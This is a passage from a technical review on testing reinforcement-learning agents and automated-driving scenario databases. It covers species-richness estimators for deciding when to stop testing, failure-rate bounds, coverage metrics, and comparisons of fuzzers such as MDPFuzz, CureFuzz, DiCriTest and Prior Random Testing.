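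The time since the last discovery is an equally poor guide. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs to test other software, on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through the code, the latest of them 18 minutes earlier. In the next 12 hours, it found only about 150 more, but the latest came 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark. A tester who relied only on the time since the last discovery would have been more inclined to stop at 12 hours than at 24, although discoveries had become much rarer by 24 hours.

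### Estimating what the tests have missed

Böhme's solution comes from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will miss some species, and has to use the sample to estimate how many. The estimate depends mostly on the rare species in the sample. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more that didn't turn up at all, but a sample in which every species turned up dozens of times has probably missed very few.

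Böhme treats each software test as an insect and the kind of behaviour it produces as a species. For a learned agent, a tester could assign each episode to one cell in behaviour space, such as a combination of the pole's largest angle and the cart's largest distance from the middle. Let n be the number of episodes, S the number of cells reached, f₁ the number reached exactly once and f₂ the number reached exactly twice.

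The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode reaches a new cell is

f₁ / n.

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of reachable cells is

S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose 200 independent episodes reach 50 cells, 12 of them once and 8 twice. The chance that the next episode reaches a new cell is 12/200, or 6%, so the tester should expect to run about 17 more episodes to find one. The factor (n − 1)/n is almost 1, so the estimated total is 50 + 144/16 = 59 cells. By these estimates, the tests have reached 85% of the cells, but 94% of future episodes will land in cells already reached, because episodes rarely reach the missing ones.

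The same figures help the tester decide whether to continue. If Q is the estimated number of cells still unseen, here 9, Böhme's method for extrapolating coverage predicts that m more episodes will find

Q × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nQ + f₁))ᵐ]

new cells. Another 200 episodes should find six or seven, and the chance of a new cell should then be about 1.6%. Böhme cites advice from ecologists not to extrapolate beyond twice the original sample size, which in this example is 400 episodes.

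Chao1 estimates a lower bound, and the true total can be far higher. For example, the agent might have 375 reachable cells, of which nine come up in about 4.7% of episodes each, 36 in 1.5% each and 330 in only 0.01% each. Two hundred episodes would typically reach about 50 of these cells, 12 of them once and 8 twice, which are the counts above. The Good-Turing estimate of 6% would be almost exactly right, but the Chao1 estimate of 59 cells would be more than 300 too low. The tests provide good evidence about how often new cells will come up, but much weaker evidence about how many there are.

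Böhme's own example has the same problem. After 24 hours, the method estimated that the fuzzer had found 97.9% of the paths, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The number of known paths had risen by about 6% since the 24-hour mark. Böhme describes this as a rise of only two percentage points, to 99.7%, but the two percentages are based on different estimated totals. After 12 hours, the estimated total had been about 6,370, well above the 5,408 estimated after a week.

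Testers can also use these estimates to estimate an upper limit on the chance of failure. Suppose that all 200 episodes passed and that the tester records pass or fail as part of each episode's kind. Any failure would then be a new kind, so the chance of a failure on the next run can't exceed the chance of a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a research roadmap that develops this idea, calls the remaining chance of finding an error the residual risk. In this example, its estimated upper limit is 6%.

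The Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the behaviour into kinds. If the only kinds are "pass" and "fail", all 200 episodes belong to one kind, so no kind has appeared exactly once. The estimate is then 0/200, but the agent could still fail on the next run.

### What breaks the estimates

The formulas assume that every episode is an independent draw from the same distribution. A test generator that chooses tests by novelty violates this assumption by design. If it sends each of 50 episodes to a different cell, every cell has appeared once and the estimated chance of a new one is 100%, even if only 50 cells exist. A generator that keeps altering a few critical tests can make the estimate too low, because it revisits the same cells and few of them appear only once.

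Böhme's fuzzer also learned from earlier results, and the estimators still performed reasonably well on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of testing, with some exceptions. Ten minutes into one run, the tests had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the method predicted that this would rise to 71.7% after 15 minutes. It rose to 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted its inputs and reached new parts of the program. A tester who uses an adaptive generator could run a separate set of random episodes and calculate the estimates from those alone.

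Treating every state as a separate sample causes a different error. Two hundred full cart-pole episodes contain 100,000 states, but consecutive states are nearly the same. If one episode enters an unusual cell and stays there for ten steps, the cell has ten visits and doesn't count as rare, even though only one of the 200 episodes reached it. The Good-Turing estimate could therefore be close to zero even if testing were still finding new cells often.

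The solution is to count episodes instead of steps. Böhme describes a model for tests that can each belong to several species, as when one input executes many lines of code. For an agent, f₁ would be the number of cells visited in exactly one episode, and dividing it by the number of episodes, n, would give roughly the number of new cells to expect in the next episode. If 40 cells appeared in only one of 200 episodes, the tester should expect about one new cell for every five further episodes.

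Retraining the agent makes the old counts unreliable because the new network may reach different cells, or the same cells at different frequencies. Changing the distribution of starts has the same effect. In either case, the tester would have to collect a new sample. Böhme similarly points out that estimates for a fuzzer apply only to the inputs it can generate.

### A bound on the failure rate

A tester who cares only about how often the agent fails can get a bound without defining any cells. If the agent fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

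p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all n episodes pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 200 episodes, the bound is 1.5%. This is tighter than the 6% from the Good-Turing estimate, which counts every kind of new behaviour, not just failures.

The bound never reaches zero, and a small bound requires many tests. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 passes in a row. Uesato and colleagues found that a humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need 330,000 passes in a row to show that a successor fails less often.

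The failure bound and a coverage score can change independently. Suppose one tester runs 1,000 episodes from cart-pole's default starts, another runs 1,000 from the wider ranges of Lin and colleagues, and neither sees a failure. Both get a bound of 0.3%, but the second test set covers far more starting configurations. Each bound holds only for the distribution of starts that its tester used, so the first doesn't apply to a cart that starts near the edge.

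Coverage counts rare and common cells equally, whereas the failure rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. A dangerous situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes adds a full cell to the coverage score but hardly affects the failure rate. Tests that a generator picks for novelty can raise coverage, but the tester can't simply include them in n, because they are not random draws from the conditions of use.

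### How complete is a database of driving scenarios?

Companies that test automated vehicles face the same problem in deciding when to stop collecting driving data. They record traffic, extract scenarios such as one car cutting in front of another, and use these to build simulated tests. A scenario missing from the data will probably be missing from the tests too.

Some measures of this data are pseudo-coverage metrics. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019), de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues estimated the probability distribution of what happens on the road and used the estimate's expected error to judge whether they had enough data. More data reduces this error, but never to zero. The 2024 paper on scenario databases lists the lack of an achievable 100% as a disadvantage of this approach and proposes four measures that can reach 100%.

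The first uses tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage(n) = the sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The score is 100% when every combination of tag and category has at least n examples.

The other measures check whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings. Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant vehicles that have a main role in at least one scenario. A stricter version checks whether they have such a role for the whole time they are relevant.

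De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and applied 18 tags. Each of the 180 combinations had at least ten examples, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. Raising n to 20 would lower it to 99.4%, because four combinations had between 12 and 17 examples. In all four, the vehicle under study changed lanes, and in two of them another vehicle changed lanes to the right.

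Time-based coverage was only about 75%. In the remaining moments, there was no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) would have raised the score to 100%. That addition may be sensible, but de Gelder and colleagues point out that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%. Those two categories would provide almost no information about traffic.

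Adding more detailed categories helps to account for everything in the recordings, but it also creates combinations with few or no examples, which lowers the tag score. Some combinations may hardly exist, such as a car cutting in on a road with one lane. The paper leaves open what score would be high enough. It also distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether the data is missing details, and leaves measuring completeness to later work.

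Other researchers estimate what a database is missing. In a thesis within the StreetWise scenario project, Celin estimated how many classes of scenario an automated vehicle might face, using expert knowledge and estimators from biology. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data would be enough to find any category above a chosen frequency.

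They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from highD into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had appeared. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence that every category has appeared.

| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
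|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The data set had 14,058 scenes, enough only for 64 categories and a probability of 1 in 1,000. The figures are approximate because they come from 100,000 simulations, and a fully precise result would have taken trillions.

Much of the table follows from the 3/n bound. To have a 95% chance of seeing a category with probability p, a tester needs about 3/p scenes, which is 3,000, 30,000 or 300,000 for the three rows. The number of known categories matters only if some of them are as rare as the imaginary one or rarer. A category that appears in only one of the 9,841 training scenes would alone require about 29,500 scenes. Such categories probably explain the jump from 3,853 to 29,986 in the first row. In the last row, the number of categories makes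 almost no difference.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories need more data, while broader ones may group scenes that are different. They found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories, and a poster by Rossberg (2026) presents the same trade-off as something to analyse quantitatively. Their results are also limited because they balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. A category's frequency in this data therefore differs from its frequency on a motorway, and so does the number of scenes a tester would have to record to find it.

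Pooling data can help with rare scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project, SUNRISE, that lets users search several databases as if they were one. But users still need a standard for judging whether a larger database is complete. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes one such database, argues that completeness can be assessed for a particular use but not for a whole database, because different uses need different levels of detail.

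Practitioners have not settled the question either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who test automated driving systems at several companies. Participants described ways to keep adding scenarios from road data and generators, but none reported an established method for deciding when they had enough.

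## How do test generators combine novelty and criticality?

Most programs that search for failures in learned agents repeat the same loop:

1. Pick a test from a store of earlier ones.
2. Change its starting configuration slightly.
3. Run the agent from the new start.
4. Score the episode and check whether it failed.
5. Decide whether to keep the new test in the store, and return to step 1.

The scores affect which tests the generator picks and which it keeps. If it scores only novelty, it runs most of its tests where the agent is safe. One cart-pole agent failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, so a thousand tests spread evenly over its starting states would probably include only two or three failures.

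A generator that scores only criticality tends to keep finding similar failures. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, searches for starting configurations with a high predicted risk of failure. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, ran it 50 times on an agent that parks a car. The median run found 14.5 failures, but in at least half of the runs, all the failing configurations belonged to a single cluster. The agent still failed in about five different ways from these similar configurations.

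A test generator has to divide its simulation runs between novelty and criticality. A test close to a known failure will probably fail too, but it may only show the same weakness again. Tests in unexplored regions will probably pass, though any that fail are more likely to show something new.

### Novelty as low density

MDPFuzz was an early general tool of this kind. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tried it on five systems: two simulated cars, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a group of agents that must reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker. The group, the walker and one of the cars were trained with reinforcement learning.

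MDPFuzz picks a stored start more often if small changes to it have a large effect on the agent's reward. If r is the reward from start s, and r′ is the reward after shifting the start by a small amount Δs, then

sensitivity(s) = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖.

The chance of picking a start is its sensitivity divided by the total sensitivity of all stored starts. For example, if shifting a cart-pole start by 0.02 lowers the reward from 500 to 300, its sensitivity is 10,000. A start from which the agent earns 500 points either way has a sensitivity of 0.

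After running a new test, MDPFuzz estimates how common its sequence of states is. It fits a smooth probability density to the states seen so far, built from several bell curves. An episode in a region of low density is novel. For an episode with states s₀ to s_M,

density = p(s₀) × the product, over all steps t, of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so MDPFuzz needs to model only single states and pairs of consecutive states. In one of the driving tasks, an episode has 100 states of 17 numbers each, so a pair has 34 numbers and a whole episode has 1,700.

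Estimating density is faster than measuring distances. Pang and colleagues found that comparing a new driving episode with stored ones took 54 seconds for 1,000 stored episodes and 157 seconds for 3,000. Estimating the density took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many episodes were stored.

MDPFuzz keeps a passing test in its store if its reward is lower than that of the test it came from, or if its density is below a threshold. In an example from the paper, the threshold is 0.01 and a new episode has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps it and updates the model. The update raises the episode's density to 0.048, and later ones like it no longer count as novel. MDPFuzz records failing tests but does not put them in the store, so it never changes them to make new tests. However, the passing test that led to a failure stays in the store and can lead to other failures nearby.

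The density fails the earlier check on units. Halving the unit of every variable in the driving task would divide the density of a 100-state episode by 2¹⁷⁰⁰. A threshold of 0.01 can therefore work only with one particular scaling, and the tester has to choose the threshold again for each environment and episode length.

MDPFuzz tested each system for 12 hours and found 598 failures in total, with more than 80 for each system. It found 164 collisions for the car trained by reinforcement learning, while two hours of random sampling had found one. At that rate, random sampling would have found about six in 12 hours, but one collision is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The total of 598 also doesn't show how many failures were essentially the same.

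### Novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz replaces the density with the error of a neural network. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, start with two networks of the same design. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to give the same output as the target for every state the tests visit. If T(s) and P(s) are their outputs for state s, then

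novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The target's output has no meaning of its own, but the predictor has been trained much less on rare states than on common ones, so a large prediction error suggests a new kind of state. An episode's novelty is the average error over its states.

Averaging the errors over an episode can hide a short but unusual event. Suppose 95 states of an episode have an error of 0.01 and the other five, in which the pole almost falls, have 0.5. The average is 0.0345, so an episode in which every state has an error of 0.04 would rank as more novel, although none of its states is very unusual. The errors also tend to shrink as the predictor learns, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to exceed later in the test.

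To decide which test to change next, CureFuzz combines three scores into an "energy":

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd.

Here r is the reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The user balances novelty and criticality by choosing the weights α, β and γ. When Lin and colleagues reran CureFuzz, they scaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and set α to 5, β to 0.01 and γ to 1. By the published formula, going from the best reward to the worst would then add 0.99 to the energy, while raising the novelty from 0 to 1 would add only 0.01. The actual balance may differ, since Lin and colleagues found that the program's settings don't match the formulas in the paper. Like MDPFuzz, CureFuzz also keeps a passing test if it is novel enough or earns less reward than the test it came from.

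He et al. tested CureFuzz on the same five systems as MDPFuzz, with five runs of 12 hours each. CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on all five systems. It averaged 295 failures against 120 for the car trained by reinforcement learning, and 658 against 126 for the walker. The gain was smallest for aircraft, with 268 against 183.

Part of the gain might come from speed, since a faster tool can run more tests in 12 hours. CureFuzz took 0.008 seconds to analyse a test of that car, compared with 0.855 for MDPFuzz. But speed should help most where simulations are short, and the aircraft and the group of agents, which have short simulations, had the smallest gains.

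Removing the novelty score from CureFuzz tests more directly whether the score helps. Without it, CureFuzz found 46 failures instead of 295 for the car trained by reinforcement learning, and 367 instead of 658 for the walker. So the novelty score helped find failures as well as making the tests more varied.

He and colleagues also counted distinct failures by dividing each variable into intervals and counting the cells that contained a failure. With 100 intervals per variable, the 268 aircraft failures occupied only 17 cells, or about 16 failures per cell. The number of intervals strongly affects how CureFuzz and MDPFuzz compare. For the car trained by reinforcement learning, with five intervals per variable, CureFuzz found failures in 10 cells and MDPFuzz in 9. With 100 intervals, the counts were 89 and 30. For the walker, every failure counted as distinct, so the count gives no information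 beyond the total number of failures.

A less varied search sometimes found more failures. For the group of agents, G-Model, a generative model that produces tests, found 185 failures on average, compared with 85 for CureFuzz, although G-Model covered fewer states. In many of the failures G-Model found, agents started near the edges of the permitted area.

### One best test for each behaviour

Quality-diversity search handles the trade-off by comparing tests only with others that led to similar behaviour. The tester chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their ranges into cells. If a new test leads to behaviour in an empty cell, the program stores it, however safe the episode was. If the cell is occupied, the new test replaces the stored one only if it is more critical.

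In cart-pole, the features could be the pole's largest angle and the cart's largest distance from the middle. A test in which the cart drifts far while the pole stays upright then has its own cell and doesn't compete with tests in which the pole nearly falls. This avoids weighing novelty against criticality in one formula. But the tester has to choose the features, and tests that differ only in other ways share a cell.

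Mazouni and colleagues, who also replicated MDPFuzz, applied this approach to reinforcement learning agents. According to Lin and colleagues, their method describes each episode by two features and uses low reward as a sign of criticality. Lin and colleagues reran MAP-Elites, the version that had performed best in most of Mazouni and colleagues' cases. It generated many failures but concentrated on small parts of the scenario parameter space. In cart-pole, it missed failures that started with the cart almost stationary at the left edge.

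On average, it needed 1,617 tests to find its first failure in cart-pole, compared with 492 for random testing. In mountain car, it needed 656 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing. It did well in mountain car because tests near the failures also earned low rewards, while in cart-pole all passing tests earn the same reward.

The rerun also used entropy to measure how diverse the starts were. In cart-pole, the scores imply that a typical test from quality-diversity search was about a third as far from its tenth-nearest neighbour as a typical random test was. But quality-diversity search is designed to vary behaviour, not starts, so a low score for starts doesn't show that it failed at its aim. Lin and colleagues also had to adapt settings from another task for three of the four environments, which may have made the method perform worse.

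### Keeping both objectives separate

INDAGO-Nexus, which Bartlett and colleagues built on Indago, treats risk and diversity as separate objectives. The risk score comes from Indago's predictor, and the diversity score measures how far a start is from those already selected. The tool searches with these two scores and runs the agent only on the starts it finally selects.

Suppose that four candidates have the following scores:

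- A has a risk of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1.
- B has a risk of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.6.
- C has a risk of 0.2 and a diversity of 0.8.
- D has a risk of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.5.

The program can discard D, because B is better on both scores. A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. The program then has to pick one of the three. It could pick A, the riskiest, or B, the "knee point", where improving one score would greatly worsen the other. The program evolves a population of 50 candidates until the front stops improving, selects one, and starts again.

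The main version measures diversity by the average distance to all selected tests, which can fail to distinguish a test that fills a gap from one that repeats an earlier test. For example, if the selected tests are at 0 and 1 on a line, a new test at 0.5 and an exact repeat of the test at 0 both have an average distance of 0.5. The alternative version simplifies the variables, groups the tests into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre.

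In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than Indago (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more kinds of failure (7 against 5). It also found more kinds for a self-driving car (5.5 against 3), while both found one kind for a simulated humanoid. Bartlett and colleagues counted kinds by clustering the trajectories of failed episodes. The search never uses these trajectories, so the count is a reasonably independent check on whether varied starting conditions lead to varied failures.

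For the self-driving car, however, the starts of the failures were no more varied than Indago's (an entropy of 57 against 62), although the search was meant to increase this variety. Choosing the riskiest candidate instead of the knee point raised the entropy to 75 and found 6 kinds of failure instead of 5.5. So the gain in this task doesn't seem to come from preferring the knee point, although that preference clearly helped in parking.

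Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner. Indago's times are almost identical from run to run, with the middle half of the parking runs spanning only 0.03 around a median of 150.53, so they look more like a fixed search period than the time each search took. Some of the self-driving experiments also ran on a different machine, where they were considerably faster. For both reasons, the difference in time is weaker evidence than the difference in kinds of failure.

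### Cells in the parameter space

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) decides when to stop searching one region and move to another. It divides the scenario parameter space into cells and records how many tests each has had and how many failed. A cell's criticality is the fraction of its tests that failed, so one failure in three tests gives 1/3. This estimate is unreliable when a cell has had few tests, since a cell with one failure in one test would rank above a cell with 30 failures in 40 tests.

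While enough recent tests fail, the generator makes small changes to stored tests, preferring those whose results are most sensitive to change. When the share of failures drops below a threshold, it moves to an untested cell. In the recommended setting, it picks one next to a high-criticality cell 80% of the time, since failures often continue across the border, and the rest of the time it picks any untested cell. Preferring neighbours gives little guidance when there are many variables, because a cell has 8 neighbours in two dimensions, 80 in four and about 3.5 billion in 20.

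DiCriTest also uses the behaviour observed in each run. It keeps a passing test if the task score is worse than that of the test it came from, or if the trajectory is unusual under the same kind of density that MDPFuzz uses. This helps when tests from the same cell lead to very different episodes.

Chu and colleagues compared it with MDPFuzz on the same types of task. They report an average gain of 56.23% in critical scenarios, meaning episodes in which the agent failed or exceeded the permitted number of attempts. The average depends heavily on the car trained by reinforcement learning, where the gain was 183.33%, while the other four gains were between 19.84% and 30.81%. Chu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and each driving comparison used only 600 tests, so a different random seed might change the result considerably.

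DiCriTest also covered more cells than MDPFuzz in all five environments:

- For aircraft, coverage rose from 98 to 135 cells, or by 37.76%.
- For the group of agents, it rose from 473 to 645, or by 36.36%.
- For the walker, it rose from 123 to 151, or by 22.76%.
- For the car trained by reinforcement learning, it rose from 9 to 42, or by 366.67%.
- For the car trained by imitation, it rose from 14 to 67, or by 378.57%.

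This is the clearest case of a method judged by the measure it optimises, because DiCriTest deliberately moves to untested cells and MDPFuzz doesn't use the cells at all. Random testing covered even more cells for aircraft (303) and the group of agents (783), but it found fewer failures than either tool.

The coverage formula counts every tested cell, but Chu and colleagues present the results as the diversity of critical scenarios. If the score counts only cells with a failure, random testing did better than it seems. For aircraft, the reported gains imply that random testing found 358 failures and DiCriTest found 973. Under that reading, random testing's failures would have occupied 303 cells and DiCriTest's only 135.

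The trajectory results are mixed. Chu and colleagues report average trajectory density, where a lower value means more varied behaviour. The average fell in three environments but rose for the walker and for the car trained by reinforcement learning. They call both rises slight, but the car's value in their table rose about 4,000-fold. They suggest that different starts led to similar kinds of failure. If so, covering more cells there did not uncover more kinds of failure.

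### When reward gives no guidance

Most of these generators use reward to judge whether a passing test came close to failure. Lin and colleagues argue that this works badly for a well-trained agent because its reward is nearly always high. In cart-pole, all passing tests earn the same reward, so none can score lower than the passing test it came from, and most starting states have zero sensitivity. MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests on average to find its first cart-pole failure, almost five times as many as random testing.

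Reward can also lead the search away from failures. This happened in lunar lander because some safe starts in the middle of the range earned low rewards. In mountain car, by contrast, low rewards surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after an average of 96 tests.

Lin and colleagues' alternative, Prior Random Testing (PRT), uses a tester's knowledge of which starts are hard instead of the agent's reward. It tests the regions with hard starts first and then spreads tests evenly over the rest. Unlike the other methods, it uses the positions of earlier tests but not their results, so a tester could generate all the tests before running any.

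PRT chooses a value for one variable at a time. It finds the variable with the widest gap and places the new value in or near the middle of that gap, or near the edge of the range if the widest gap is there. It then keeps only the earlier tests closest to this value and repeats this for the next variable. After 255 cart-pole tests, for example, it keeps about a quarter of the remaining tests each time, so it considers all 255 for the first variable, then about 64, 16 and 4 for the next three.

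In the study, PRT needed on average 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure. The averages over 20 runs were 63 tests against 492 in cart-pole, 70 against 533 in lunar lander, 444 against 2,177 in mountain car, and 525 against 1,261 for the humanoid.

The reduction in tests for the humanoid may be smaller than it looks. This agent failed 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find one failure, and 525 is only 41% fewer. Twenty runs are too few to measure the average precisely. The humanoid results also didn't show a statistically significant advantage over CureFuzz or quality-diversity search.

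PRT clearly beat MDPFuzz in cart-pole and lunar lander, but MDPFuzz needed fewer tests in mountain car. Lin and colleagues had set PRT to start in the middle of the range, but the failures were off to one side. However, MDPFuzz's 96 tests seem to exclude the 2,000 passing tests used to prepare it, since those would have taken over 9 seconds at the speed of random testing and the total time reported for MDPFuzz is 4.7 seconds. Including them would remove nearly all of its advantage over random testing.

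PRT also produced the most varied tests, as measured by entropy, in every environment. This is weak evidence that it finds different failures, because entropy measures how evenly the starts are spread, and PRT is designed to spread them evenly. The number of tests before the first failure is better evidence because it depends on the agent, but it doesn't show how many different failures PRT would find with more testing.

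The argument about reward doesn't apply to every measure of criticality. In cart-pole, a tester could replace reward with the smallest normalised margin, which distinguishes a passing episode where the pole leaned to 11° from one where it barely moved. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz could then keep tests that came closer to failure. Lin and colleagues didn't try this, so their results show that reward was a poor guide but don't rule out other guidance from the agent's behaviour.

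### What counts as different

Two tests can count as different under one method and similar under another. Suppose a good cart-pole agent starts near the left end of the permitted range in one test and near the right end in the other, and brings the cart to the middle both times. PRT treats the tests as very different because their starts are far apart. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz would measure less difference because most states in the two episodes are almost the same. Quality-diversity search would put both tests in one cell if its features were the largest pole angle and the largest distance from the middle, since neither depends on which side the cart starts on.

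The reverse happens when a badly trained agent lets the pole fall to different sides from almost identical starts. PRT and the diversity score in INDAGO-Nexus would count the starts as near-duplicates, while MDPFuzz and CureFuzz could count the episodes as new. DiCriTest could also count them as new through its trajectory score, but not through its cells. A tester may prefer varied starts for finding where the agent is weak, but needs a measure of behaviour to find out how it fails.

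The table compares the methods. For quality-diversity search, the last column gives the measures in Lin and colleagues' rerun.

| Method | Space | Novelty score | Criticality score | How success was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | States | Low density of the state sequence | Low reward, and sensitivity of reward to small changes | Failures found in 12 hours |
| CureFuzz | States | Error in predicting a fixed random network | Low reward, and change in the final state after a small shift | Failures, cells with failures and state coverage in 12 hours |
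| Quality-diversity search | Behaviour | Whether the behaviour cell is empty | Low reward compared with the test in the same cell | Tests and time to first failure, and entropy of starts |
| INDAGO-Nexus | Scenario parameters | Distance to selected tests or to the nearest cluster centre | Predicted probability of failure | Failures, clusters of failed trajectories, entropy and time to first failure |
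| DiCriTest | Scenario parameters and behaviour | Untested cells, and low density of the trajectory | Share of failures in a cell, and task score | Failures, cells covered, distance between starts and trajectory density |
| Prior Random Testing | Scenario parameters | Widest gap, one variable at a time | Tester's judgement of which starts are hard | Tests and time to first failure, and entropy of starts |

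## Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

In the comparisons between test generators, higher coverage did not always mean more failures found. DiCriTest covered more cells than MDPFuzz and found more failures, but random testing covered more aircraft cells than either and found fewer failures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews 89 papers and describes their underlying assumption that tests with greater coverage are more likely to uncover errors. It also lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

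The assumption can mean at least three things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Test sets with higher coverage contain more failures. | Collect many test sets for one agent and correlate coverage with failures. |
| They also contain more failures when all the sets are the same size. | Do the same with sets that all have the same number of tests. |
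| A generator finds more failures if coverage guides it. | Run one generator with and without its coverage score, several times, with equal numbers of tests. |

When test sets can be of any size, those with higher coverage are almost bound to contain more failures. The cart-pole agent failed 226 of 100,000 random tests. If we divide its starting states into 10,000 cells, 100 random tests occupy about 1% of the cells and contain 0.23 failures on average, while 10,000 random tests occupy about 63% and contain about 23 failures. Coverage and failures both increase only because the larger set has a hundred times as many tests.

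When two test sets are the same size, the one with higher coverage could contain more failures or fewer. Suppose one tester runs 1,000 tests in 1,000 different cells chosen at random. These cover 10% of the grid and should contain two or three failures. Another tester finds a failure early and runs the remaining tests close to it. That set might cover only a few dozen cells and still contain hundreds of failures, nearly all of the same kind. So the answer also depends on whether the tester counts failures or kinds of failure.

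### The dispute over code coverage

Researchers first argued about test-set size when testing ordinary programs. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes assembled 31,000 test sets for five large programs and counted how many planted faults each set exposed. When they held the number of tests fixed, the correlation between code coverage and exposed faults was only low to moderate.

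*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) argues that experimenters should not manipulate test set size directly. A tester with a coverage target adds tests until the set reaches it, so the larger test set is part of how the target works. Holding size fixed therefore compares test sets that nobody would have built.

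The objection is reasonable when people write tests by hand, because a coverage target may lead them to write more. It is weaker for an agent in a simulator, where a program can generate another 10,000 random starts without any target. The tester therefore needs to know whether using coverage works better than simply running more tests.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that are active, is the closest equivalent of code coverage for a neural network. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, of which 30 are active at one step, and 25 of those plus 10 others are active at the next. Coverage is 30% at the first step and 35% at the second. Cumulative coverage, which counts every neuron active at either step, is 40%.

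In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images for image classifiers to raise neuron coverage. The resulting test sets detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the classifiers towards a narrower range of answers.

In the same year, *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* by Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues studied two agents with different networks in mountain car. Each agent went through five rounds of 1,000 training episodes. Cumulative coverage during training averaged 95% for one agent and 86% for the other. In later tests, the agent with 95% coverage reached the flag in 42% of episodes and the other in 77%.

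The more successful agent had higher cumulative coverage in the tests, but it also ran about 74,000 test episodes, compared with 37,000 for the other agent. More episodes give more neurons a chance to become active, so test-set size may explain the difference in coverage.

Trujillo and colleagues also correlated neuron coverage with reward. The correlation was close to zero (−0.06) for the weaker agent and −0.56 for the stronger one. In mountain car, the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag, so a low reward means a slow or failed episode. Coverage therefore tended to be higher when the stronger agent did badly, which a tester looking for failures might find encouraging.

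However, the plots of coverage and reward follow the agents through training, when the network changes from one episode to the next. An improving agent earns more reward and probably visits fewer kinds of state, which would produce a negative correlation between coverage and reward without showing anything about test sets. Trujillo and colleagues attribute this correlation to exploration, which activates more neurons but includes actions that don't help the car. But with their settings, the share of random actions drops to its minimum of 1% early in the 1,000 episodes, so exploration can't explain much of what happens later. The study shows that neuron coverage is a poor measure of an agent's success, but it doesn't compare the failures found by different test sets.

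### Speed and test-set size

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five test generators, namely MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, QDFuzz (a quality-diversity search) and SeqDivFuzz. SeqDivFuzz is designed to cover a broad range of states by stopping an episode early if its states resemble those of earlier episodes.

Each method had 12 hours per environment, and the researchers repeated every run five times. They counted a failure only if a second, stronger agent passed the same test. Without this check, a generator that seeks out unusual starts may get credit for tests that no agent could pass.

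The table gives the average number of failures in 12 hours, and the number per 100 tests.

| Method | Mountain car: failures | Per 100 tests | Two-legged walker: failures | Per 100 tests | Simulated car: failures | Per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 0.91 | 8,026 | 1.81 | 157 | 6.61 |
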